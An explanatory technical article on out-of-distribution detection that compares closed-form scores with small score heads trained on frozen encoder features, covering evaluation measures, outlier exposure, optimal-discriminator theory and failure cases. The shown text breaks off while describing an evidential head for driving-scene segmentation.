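# Out-of-distribution detection with a small trained score head on a frozen encoder

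## The task, the frozen encoder and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the model's training data. It is needed because a classifier returns an answer for any input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who uploads a selfie to a food classifier. Without a detector, the classifier labels the selfie as a dish. A detector runs beside the classifier and flags such inputs, so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. Inputs are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the distribution that the detector should treat as familiar, and OOD if they come from any other.

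Many detectors start from a large pretrained network, the encoder, which turns an input x into a feature vector z, typically several hundred numbers long. To limit training compute, one design freezes the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and trains only a small function of z called the score head. The head's output ranks inputs from familiar to unfamiliar. The main alternative is a closed-form score, a formula that uses stored statistics or the network's existing outputs and needs no gradient training. These formulas take little or no extra compute, so a head is worth training only if it detects unfamiliar inputs better than they do.

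### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

In an ordinary classifier, a last linear layer turns z into one number per class, the logit f_c. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, which do not include "none of these", so all of the selfie's probability has to go to the dishes. It could spread evenly, with one per cent for each of a hundred dishes, but the exponential makes that unusual, because a class that leads another by five logits gets about 148 times its probability. Ordinary training does not push towards an even spread either, because the loss is lower when the right class gets a high probability on the training inputs, and it does not directly constrain the probabilities on any other input.

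Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) report a less artificial case in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their classifier, trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, gave a photograph of a house number a top probability of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image.

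*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t, must give high-confidence predictions somewhere far from the training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of x plus a constant. Scaling up an input moves it outward along a straight line, which eventually stays in a single region. Beyond that point, the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the distance travelled, so the probability of one class tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes share the same linear part in a region.

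The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, but pixel values are bounded, so for images the measured cases are stronger evidence than the theorem. Hein and colleagues also prove that a network that instead computes closeness to stored training points gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data. Overconfidence far from the data is therefore a property of common architectures rather than of classification itself.

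A top probability can be a poor measure of confidence but still rank inputs reasonably well, and detection requires only the ranking. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, the noise images tended to receive lower top probabilities than real digits, even though 91% looks nearly certain.

### A score, a threshold and two measures

A detector computes a score S(z), here always higher for more familiar inputs, and compares it with a threshold λ:

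accept x as ID if S(z) ≥ λ; flag x as OOD if S(z) < λ

Choosing λ requires no OOD examples. It is usually set so that a high share of ID inputs, say 95%, passes, as Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) describe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. Some authors flip the sign of the score so that a higher score means a more unusual input, but this makes no substantive difference.

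The standard measure of a score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as λ varies over its full range. AUROC equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a score that separates the two groups perfectly.

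With few inputs, AUROC can be calculated by counting pairs. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three OOD inputs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives nine ID–OOD pairs. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all three OOD inputs, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The ID input therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a head's output need not be a probability or have any particular scale.

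FPR95 uses a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when λ is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. In the toy example, accepting at least 95% of the three ID inputs means accepting all three, so λ drops to 0.4. The detector then also accepts the OOD input at 0.6, which makes the rate one in three. These are called false positives because the convention treats ID as the positive class.

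*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods, counts OOD inputs as positive instead. The false-positive rate is then the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs, which generally differs from the rate when ID inputs count as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are, and for anyone running a detector that is a serious gap. Take a stream of 100,000 inputs of which 100 are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, and an FPR95 of 20%:

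| | Inputs | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| ID | 99,900 | 94,905 | 4,995 |

The detector catches four-fifths of the OOD inputs, but only 80 of its 5,075 alarms are real, about one in 63. For half the alarms to be real while the detector still caught 80 OOD inputs, it could flag no more than 80 of the 99,900 ID inputs. It would then have to accept 99.92% of the ID inputs, and FPR95 doesn't measure performance at that threshold. To address this problem, Hendrycks and Gimpel added a second measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. This area depends on the base rate, so its value on a balanced test set is a poor guide to performance on a stream where OOD inputs are rare.

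### Kinds of shift

An input can differ from the ID data through semantic shift or covariate shift. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from the ID data, such as a photograph of an apple given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. In covariate shift, the input looks different but its correct label stays the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry dog, which is still a dog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In medicine, the usual causes are image quality, acquisition protocol and a change of hospital, according to the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024).

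Covariate shift is a change in P(X) without a change in P(Y|X), where X is the input and Y is its label (*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2025). Definitions of semantic shift are less settled. Yang and colleagues describe it as a change in P(Y), the mix of labels, which also changes P(X). Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, describe it as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) held fixed. Real examples rarely satisfy this second definition, because pictures of a new class, such as apples, are also new inputs. In practice, both definitions refer to the appearance of new classes.

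Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on the job. Zhang and colleagues treat the blurry dog as ID, so they want a system that accepts it and flags the apple. Every method they tried had difficulty doing both. The medical survey wants covariate-shifted scans found, partly so that the model can learn from them. A high score for a scan from a new hospital can therefore be right for one project and wrong for another.

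OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the ID data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) use CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Its hundred classes include mammals, flowers, trees and vehicles. Photographs from CIFAR-10 are near-OOD because its classes, such as cats and trucks, are different but of a similar sort. House numbers from the SVHN dataset are far-OOD. At the time, the best published AUROC was around 0.99 for SVHN and around 0.85 for CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues estimated human performance on the CIFAR-10 task by doing it themselves, and reached 0.96.

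The border between near-OOD and far-OOD is partly conventional. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), used "near" for semantic shift alone and "far" for semantic shift plus an obvious change of style. ImageNet-1K has a thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by meaning. They instead sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, which makes near-OOD harder there by construction.

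### Where the training happens

Closed-form scores require no gradient training after the encoder is trained. Some use the classifier's outputs directly. Others need one pass over the ID data to collect means, covariances or feature vectors.

Adding a score head to the frozen encoder requires a small training run. The head may be a single linear layer or a small neural network. It may be trained on ID features alone or also on training outliers, which are examples labelled OOD. The gradient stops at z, so training updates the head but not the encoder.

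Full training also updates the encoder. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a whole CIFAR-10 classifier with two extra penalties, one for ID inputs that scored too much like outliers and one for training outliers that scored too much like ID inputs. Average FPR95 over six OOD test sets was 3.3%, compared with 33.0% for the same score on the original network. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of full training, because the fine-tuned model also learned from a large web-scraped collection of outliers. Wang and colleagues studied an older method of this type, which was excellent on small benchmarks but struggled at ImageNet scale. They attributed much of the small-scale success to overlap between the training outliers and the test outliers.

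Retraining also made the classifier less accurate in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results. The standard network classifies 77.25% of ID test images correctly, and applying a score after training does not change that. All twelve retrained networks with a reported accuracy did worse. Most lost only one or two percentage points, but the worst fell to 61.6%.

### What freezing buys and what it rules out

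The first benefit is that the original model's predictions do not change, so a team can add, replace or remove a score head without revalidating the classifier.

Freezing the encoder also makes its features reusable. Sun and colleagues extract the feature vectors of the ID data once and store them. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 512 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, the stored features take up about 100 megabytes. Training a head then means reading these features repeatedly, without running the encoder again. A linear head on them has 513 parameters. The classifier has to compute z at test time anyway, so the head adds little computation.

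One frozen encoder can serve many heads or scores at once. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) run nine scores on a single frozen CLIP model, an encoder trained on image–caption pairs. The scores also stay valid as long as the encoder is unchanged. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) point out that each update to an encoder changes its features, so stored means and covariances become outdated.

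Freezing the encoder limits how well any head can detect OOD inputs. If the encoder maps an ID input and an OOD input to the same z, then S(z) is the same for both, however S is chosen or trained. More generally, no head can separate ID from OOD inputs better than the two distributions of z allow, though it can amplify a small difference that remains in the features.

Fort and colleagues' results show that detection performance depends heavily on the encoder. They applied the same formula, the Mahalanobis distance described below, to several pretrained networks after fine-tuning each on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. AUROC was 0.817 with a convolutional network (a ResNet) and 0.962 with a hybrid of a ResNet and a vision transformer. The hybrid also had higher classification accuracy, 91.7% against 87.0%, so architecture was not the only difference between the two.

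### Four closed-form scores

**Maximum softmax probability** is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the probability of the winning class:

S(z) = max_c p_c

**Energy** uses the same logits without normalising them. Liu and colleagues define the energy of an input, at a temperature T that is usually 1, as

E(z) = −T log Σ_c exp(f_c / T), with S(z) = −E(z)

Two inputs with logits (9, 1, 1) and (5, −3, −3) have the same maximum softmax probability, 0.9993, because the gaps between their logits are identical. Their negative energies differ, at about 9.0 and 5.0. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which tends to be higher for ID inputs. The house number with a top probability of 0.99 had a negative energy of 7.1, against 11.2 for the CIFAR-10 image. Over Liu and colleagues' six test sets, scoring with energy instead of maximum softmax probability reduced average FPR95 from 51.0% to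 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on images of textures.

Both of these scores need logits, and so a classifier on top of the encoder. The other two need only features.

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far z lies from the ID data in units of the data's own spread. In the version with class labels, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, one computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix C, which averages the spread around the class means. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class:

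S(z) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The version without labels replaces the class means by the overall mean μ, and C by the covariance C₀ of all features around μ:

S(z) = −(z − μ)ᵀ C₀⁻¹ (z − μ)

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) compared Mahalanobis scores computed with and without class labels on a CIFAR-10 network, using images of house numbers as the OOD data. Both scores had an AUROC of 0.939. In other tests, which pooled scores over several layers, labels helped clearly in some cases and hurt slightly in others.

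Their explanation matters for trained heads too. Multiplying by the inverse covariance divides the squared deviation along each principal direction of the data by the variance in that direction, so a small deviation along a direction in which ID features hardly vary adds a lot to the distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi split the 512 directions into the nine with the most variance and the remaining 503. A classifier restricted to the nine kept its full 94.1% accuracy, while one restricted to the 503 reached only 20.5%. The labelled distance, however, was better at detection on the 503 directions (0.941) than on the nine (0.881). The encoder had kept information that was almost useless to the classifier, and a trained head can use this sort of information for detection.

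**k-nearest-neighbour distance** drops the assumption that features form Gaussian clouds, which Sun and colleagues tested on their own features and rejected. They scale each feature vector to length 1, store the scaled vectors of the training set, and score a new input by its distance to the k-th closest of them:

S(z) = −‖ z/‖z‖ − z_(k) ‖

Here z_(k) is the k-th closest stored vector, and k was 50 for CIFAR-10. The score needs no labels or matrix inverse, but it needs the stored vectors at test time. On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, its average FPR95 over five OOD sets was 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance computed with labels, 38.0% for energy and 57.7% for maximum softmax probability.

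That ordering does not hold everywhere. Zhang and colleagues ran all four scores, with the labelled form of Mahalanobis distance, and obtained these AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
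| k-nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |

On ImageNet's near-OOD sets, maximum softmax probability, the oldest and simplest score, performs best, and Mahalanobis distance is barely above chance. Wisell and Sekeh found close to the reverse on microscope images of tissue, using a frozen CLIP encoder. Maximum softmax probability scored between 0.30 and 0.41 on three tissue test sets, so it ranked OOD tissue as more familiar than ID tissue. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.80, 0.71 and 0.54 on the same sets, ahead of energy on each. A trained head that beats one of these formulas may well lose to another on the same data, so beating a single baseline is weak evidence that the training was worthwhile.

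## A linear head trained on a few known outliers

The most direct way to train a score head is to give it both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues tried this in 2021 on the pretrained transformers whose Mahalanobis scores appear above, to find out how much a few known outliers would help. They had in mind owners of safety-critical systems who are willing to collect a few outliers by hand, and teams that retrain their model regularly and can add each outlier they catch to the next training set.

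### A classifier with extra classes

The head is an ordinary classifier with some additional classes. Suppose that the ID data have K classes and the known outliers have O classes of their own. The head trains on cached features and consists of a linear layer and a softmax over all K + O classes:

p = softmax(Wz + b)

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, K is 100 and O is 10. The encoder, a hybrid of a ResNet and a vision transformer, outputs 768 numbers per image, so W and b together hold 110 × 769 = 84,590 parameters.

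Training minimises cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability given to the correct class. With one image per outlier class, ten outliers are up against 50,000 ID images, and a head that ignored them would have almost as low a loss as one that learned them. Fort and colleagues therefore repeat each outlier by a factor of

Γ = (N_in / N_out) × (O / K)

where N_in and N_out are the numbers of ID and outlier images. Here Γ is (50,000 / 10) × (10 / 100) = 500. Each outlier class then supplies 500 images per pass through the data, as many as each CIFAR-100 class.

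The score is the total probability of the familiar classes:

S(z) = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K

An image can still score close to 1 when the head splits its probability about evenly between "bus" and "pickup truck", both CIFAR-100 classes. Maximum softmax probability would give it about 0.5. Outliers without class labels can all go into a single class K + 1, which doesn't change how the score is computed.

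### Results on images

Fort and colleagues ran the head on two versions of the encoder. One came straight from pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled image collection. For the other, they fine-tuned the whole encoder to classify the ID data and then froze it. The last row shows results for the Mahalanobis distance, which uses no outliers, on the fine-tuned features.

| Outliers per class | CIFAR-100 ID, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 ID, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 ID, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 ID, fine-tuned |
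|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.987 | 0.944 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.995 | 0.964 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| None (Mahalanobis) | | 0.962 | | 0.985 |

On the fine-tuned CIFAR-100 features, training the head on ten outlier images in total raises AUROC from 0.962 to 0.987. The share of ID–OOD pairs ranked in the wrong order falls from 3.8% to 1.3%, and to 0.5% with ten images per class.

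In 2021, fine-tuning the encoder mattered more than adding outliers. Without fine-tuning, the head trained on ten outliers per class (0.957) was still slightly behind the Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned features, which used no outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the head remained behind even when trained on 10,000 outliers, 100 from each of 100 classes. Newer encoders have narrowed the gap. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 0.943 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with a frozen encoder, no labels and no outliers.

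Some of the head's gain may come from learning how two datasets happen to define their classes. Among the CIFAR-10 images that the Mahalanobis distance had mistaken for CIFAR-100, Fort and colleagues found a fox labelled "cat", a kangaroo labelled "deer", and many vans, which CIFAR-10 puts under "automobile" and CIFAR-100 under "bus". A general measure of unfamiliarity would not separate the two sets of vans, but a head trained on a few labelled examples can if the encoder has kept some difference between them.

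### Results on bacterial DNA

The second experiment used 250-letter stretches of bacterial DNA. The ID data were ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test outliers were 60 classes discovered after 2016. Outliers are common in this field, where 60% to 80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from classes that nobody has studied.

The encoder was a small transformer pretrained to fill in masked letters. Because this pretraining used no class labels, Fort and colleagues gave the head a hidden layer of 1,024 units so it could learn its own features. They again compared the encoder with and without fine-tuning on the ID classes, and tried both ways of labelling the outliers.

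| Outliers per class | Not fine-tuned, one outlier class | Not fine-tuned, 60 outlier classes | Fine-tuned, one outlier class | Fine-tuned, 60 outlier classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.753 | 0.750 | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.870 | 0.865 |
| 100 | 0.802 | 0.822 | 0.879 | 0.885 |

The Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned encoder reached 0.775. The head improves on this by more than it did on images, but it levels off below 0.9, even with 6,000 outliers. Sorting the outliers into their 60 classes makes the fine-tuned results slightly worse until there are 100 examples of each, presumably because one or ten sequences are too few to represent a class.

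### Known outliers and new ones

In both experiments, the training outliers come from the same classes as the test outliers. The head that scores 0.987 was trained on one CIFAR-10 cat, one truck and so on, then tested on more CIFAR-10 cats and trucks. This measures how well a head recognises more examples of the outlier classes it was trained on, not how well it detects kinds of input that no one anticipated, which is usually what people want a detector for.

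The DNA benchmark includes the data for that harder test. Its validation set has 60 further classes, discovered between 2011 and 2016, that do not appear in the test set. Training the head on those classes and testing it on the later discoveries would have imitated the real problem, in which the head must detect kinds of outlier that were unknown when it was trained. Fort and colleagues instead drew their training outliers from the test classes. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on photographs of plant disease, also tries an explicit outlier class and calls the result "an upper bound of sorts" for the case where the outliers are known and labelled in advance.

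Fort and colleagues also tested how much knowing the names of the outlier classes helps without any further training. They used CLIP, an encoder trained on image–caption pairs, to compare each image with the names of the candidate classes. They then applied a softmax to the similarities and added up the probabilities of the CIFAR-100 names. With only those names as candidates, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.695. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised it to 0.947. Adding phrases such as "the opposite of" followed by each CIFAR-100 name did not help (0.614), so the gain came from the right names and not just from having more candidates.

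Fort and colleagues call their method few-shot outlier exposure. The original outlier exposure has a stricter rule. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the term for training a detector on an auxiliary set of outliers that shares nothing with the test outliers. The hope is that cues learned from the first set will carry over to the second. For a classifier, they add a term to the loss:

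loss = cross-entropy on ID inputs + w × cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction on outliers

The second term pushes the classifier towards assigning equal probability to all K classes on each training outlier, and w was 0.5 for images. The detector then uses maximum softmax probability as before. With web images as the training outliers, average AUROC over several unseen test sets rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. These gains came from fine-tuning the whole network, so they do not show how well a head on frozen features could perform.

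Hendrycks and colleagues also tried images distorted with noise as outliers, but the classifier soon memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. The choice of outliers has remained the method's weak point. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that the method helped on most semantic shifts but not on handwritten digits. Later variants have kept the basic method and changed the details. For example, *AOE* (2026) replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the model's own prediction.

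### What the best possible head computes

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) derives what several methods that train on outliers would compute if training succeeded perfectly, which explains why the choice of outliers matters so much. The derivation starts from a binary discriminator, a head that outputs q(z), an estimate of the probability that z is ID.

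Take one point z in feature space, and let π be the true probability, within the training mixture, that an input with these features is ID. If the head outputs q there, its expected cross-entropy loss is

−π log q − (1 − π) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives π/q = (1 − π)/(1 − q), so the best output is q = π. Now write p_in(z) and p_out(z) for the densities of the ID features and the training-outlier features, r(z) for the ratio p_in(z) / p_out(z), and b for the ratio of outliers to ID inputs in the mixture. Bayes' rule gives

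π = r(z) / (r(z) + b)

For any positive mixing ratio b, this rises whenever the density ratio r(z) rises, so the best discriminator ranks inputs exactly as r(z) does. Fort and colleagues' oversampling changes only b, so it would shift a perfect head's outputs without changing how it ranks inputs. It does help a real head, which has few outliers to learn from and a limited number of training steps.

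Fort and colleagues' score, the total probability of the familiar classes, follows the same ratio. It equals one minus the total probability of the outlier classes, and for a perfectly trained head it is π, whether the outliers are grouped into one class or sixty.

The score measures how much more likely an input is under the ID data than under the training outliers. If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, no other score has a higher AUROC. The derivation gives no guarantee for outliers from other distributions.

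### Density estimation as a special case

Suppose the training outliers are uniform noise over a bounded space. Then p_out(z) is constant, so ranking by r(z) is the same as ranking by p_in(z). An estimate of the ID density therefore ranks inputs as the best discriminator between ID data and uniform noise would, even though estimating the density seems to involve no outliers.

Comparing raw images with uniform noise is useless, since almost any model can tell a photograph from random pixels. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator on CIFAR-10 images and uniform noise. Its loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs and it separated the two perfectly, but its average AUROC over seven other test sets was 0.459, slightly worse than guessing. Two generative models that estimate image density averaged 0.571 and 0.580. The discriminator and the density models are equivalent only when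 perfectly trained, and individual results varied widely. On images of house numbers, the discriminator scored 0.712 and one of the density models scored 0.071.

Densities of features can be more useful than densities of pixels, because a density depends on the coordinates. Stretching part of the space lowers the density there, but it doesn't change the ratio of p_in to p_out, because both fall by the same factor. A good encoder may spread unfamiliar images widely over the feature space. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that ranking by ID density gives the best possible AUROC when the OOD data are uniform in the chosen representation. Without class labels, the Mahalanobis distance ranks features by the density of a single Gaussian fitted to the ID data, so it implicitly compares that Gaussian with outliers spread evenly in every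 direction.

### Three scores behind several methods

Many methods that train on outliers look unrelated but come down to two quantities. One is π, and the other is the confidence of an ideal ID classifier, c(z), defined as the highest class probability given that the input is ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive three scores from them:

s₁ = π

s₂ = π × c

s₃ = π × (c − 1/K) + 1/K

A classifier can have a background class, one extra class for all outliers. Using one minus the background probability as the detection score gives s₁, and using the highest probability among the K familiar classes gives s₂.

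In outlier exposure, the training targets at a point z are the true class labels with weight π and the uniform distribution with weight 1 − π. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the weighted average of these targets, which for class k is π × P(k | z, ID) + (1 − π)/K. The outlier exposure score, s₃, is the largest of these values across the classes.

Energy training, Liu and colleagues' method of fine-tuning with outliers, penalises ID inputs whose energy is above a margin m_in and outliers whose energy is below a higher margin m_out. The expected loss at z is lowest when the energy is π × m_in + (1 − π) × m_out. Negative energy therefore rises linearly with π, so the method ranks inputs by s₁.

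The scores can rank inputs differently. Suppose K is 10, one input has π = 0.9 and c = 0.5, and another has π = 0.6 and c = 0.95. The first is more familiar according to s₁ (0.90 against 0.60), but less familiar according to s₂ (0.45 against 0.57) and s₃ (0.46 against 0.61).

Bitterwolf and colleagues also give an example in which s₃ fails. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. Half the photographs show the side that is the same in every country, so the best prediction for those gives equal probability to every country. If the training outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the classifier to make the same prediction for them, so s₃ cannot distinguish a chip from the common side of a coin. Both s₁ and s₂ can, because π is near 1 for the coin and near 0 for the chip.

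To compare the methods, they trained each one on the same architecture, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and training outliers from OpenImages, a pool of nearly nine million varied photographs. The first column shows the average FPR95 over seven test sets, none of them used in training, and the second shows AUROC on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set.

| Method and score | Average FPR95 | AUROC against CIFAR-100 |
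|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | 53.0% | 0.896 |
| Outlier exposure, s₃ | 15.2% | 0.900 |
| Background class, s₁ | 18.8% | 0.796 |
| Background class, s₂ | 16.5% | 0.905 |
| Energy training, s₁ | 18.6% | 0.769 |
| Discriminator trained jointly with a classifier, s₁ | 19.6% | 0.683 |
| The same pair, s₂ | 16.0% | 0.897 |

On average, every method does far better than an ordinary classifier, and the methods differ little from one another. Across five combinations of ID data and training outliers, the average FPR95 of the main variants ranged from 18.4% to 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for the ordinary classifier.

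On near-OOD images, all three rows that use s₁ are worse than the classifier trained without outliers. CIFAR-100's photographs resemble CIFAR-10's more than they resemble a random sample of OpenImages, so the discriminator's high density ratio is correct for the task it was trained on. Multiplying by the classifier's confidence recovers most of the loss. When CIFAR-100 is ID and CIFAR-10 is OOD, the discriminator's AUROC falls to 0.478, while an ordinary classifier gets 0.761. On that same pair, Fort and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.962 to 0.987 with ten outlier images. Their encoder was much stronger, so the absolute numbers are not comparable, but the outliers changed AUROC in opposite directions.

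Changing the training outliers had a larger effect than changing the method. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, the joint discriminator's FPR95 against CIFAR-100 was 77.5% when the training outliers came from OpenImages and 24.7% when they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection since withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. CIFAR's images come from the same collection, which probably explains much of the improvement, though the data augmentation also differed between the two runs.

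### Separate and shared discriminators

A score head on a classifier's encoder uses features trained for another purpose. An experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues bears on whether this is a handicap. They trained one discriminator as a separate network and another as an extra output on a network that was also learning to classify the ID data.

On CIFAR-10, sharing lowered the discriminator's average FPR95 from 23.5% to 19.6% and raised its AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.586 to 0.683. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, sharing barely improved the discriminator alone, lowering average FPR95 from 32.5% to 31.9%. It helped more when each discriminator was combined with its classifier under s₃, lowering FPR95 from 41.9% to 33.1%. Pairing the separately trained classifier with the shared discriminator gave nearly the same result, 33.4%, so most of the benefit came from the discriminator.

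This is encouraging for frozen features, because it suggests that a discriminator works better on features that also distinguish the ID classes. In Fort and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning the encoder on CIFAR-100's classes likewise raised the one-image result from 0.887 to 0.987. *MARVEL* (2026) still uses this kind of design, with a single fully connected layer that separates ID from OOD inputs using features shared with several classifiers.

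The test is inconclusive, though, because the outliers also shaped the shared network's features. With the classifier's own confidence as the detector, joint training reduced average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 53.0% to 29.3%. A frozen encoder cannot improve in this way. Training the classifier first, freezing it and then adding the discriminator would have separated the two effects, but Bitterwolf and colleagues did not include that experiment.

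Another practical advantage of a discriminator is that its ID examples need no class labels. In one experiment, only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels. The shared discriminator, trained on all the images, had an average FPR95 of 28.4%, compared with 86.4% for outlier exposure, which could use only the labelled tenth.

### A failure in one dimension

A single feature is enough to show how a perfectly trained head can go wrong. Let the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and let the training outliers follow N(4,1). The normalising constants cancel, and the log of the density ratio is

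log r(z) = −z²/2 + (z − 4)²/2 = 8 − 4z

This is a straight line, so a linear head can represent it exactly and will learn it with enough balanced data. The score is 8 at the ID mean, 0 at the midpoint z = 2, and −8 at the outlier mean.

A new kind of outlier at z = −6, six standard deviations from the ID mean on the side with no training outliers, gets a score of 8 + 24 = 32. The ID mean scores only 8, so the head ranks the outlier as far more familiar. It also gives the outlier a probability of being ID that is within about 10⁻¹⁴ of 1. This is the correct choice between the two training distributions, because −6 is very unlikely under N(0,1) but far less likely still under N(4,1). The Mahalanobis score, −z², is −36 at this point and 0 at the ID mean, so any reasonable threshold flags the new outlier.

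AUROC shows what the head gains and what it risks:

| Test outliers | Linear head | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| N(4,1), as in training | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| N(−6,1), new | 0.00001 | 0.99998 |

The head is slightly better on the outliers it was trained on, because it does not give high outlier scores to ID points in the left tail. On new outliers, it ranks nearly every pair of an ID point and an outlier in the wrong order. More training data of the same kind would not help, since the head is already optimal for its training problem.

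A binary linear head on 768 features computes its score along a single direction. Moving an input one way along that direction makes it look ever more familiar, but a new outlier can differ from the ID data in the 767 independent directions at right angles to it without affecting the score. Fort and colleagues' head has a direction for each of its K + O classes, so fewer directions leave the score unchanged. Far from the data, however, the probability of one class nearly always approaches 1, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem, and if that class is an ID class, the score also approaches 1.

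### Evidence from trained networks

Something similar happened when Bitterwolf and colleagues used only house numbers as training outliers for CIFAR-10. The joint discriminator separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 perfectly, but at the usual threshold it classified all uniform-noise images as in-distribution. Its AUROC was 0.552 against CIFAR-100 and 0.373 against photographs of classrooms. Multiplying its output by the classifier's confidence raised those AUROCs to 0.885 and 0.897. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s₂ as the safest choice when future outliers are unknown.

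The easy cue may be unrelated to image content. They warn that if the ID images and the outliers were resized with different interpolation methods, the discriminator can reach 100% training accuracy from that difference alone and then fail on every new test set. Collecting outliers from a different source than the ID data creates this risk. With a frozen encoder, the risk depends on whether traces of such processing remain in z.

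In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) look for unknown objects in driving scenes. They paste objects into street images, extract features from a frozen segmentation network (which assigns a class to every pixel), and train a small binary classifier to tell pasted pixels from ordinary ones. The classifier was overconfident in parts of the feature space with little training data when it was trained with plain cross-entropy.

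Their remedy is to have the head output two non-negative amounts of evidence, e_in for ID and e_out for OOD, and to compute

P(OOD) = (e_out + 1) / (e_in + e_out + 2)

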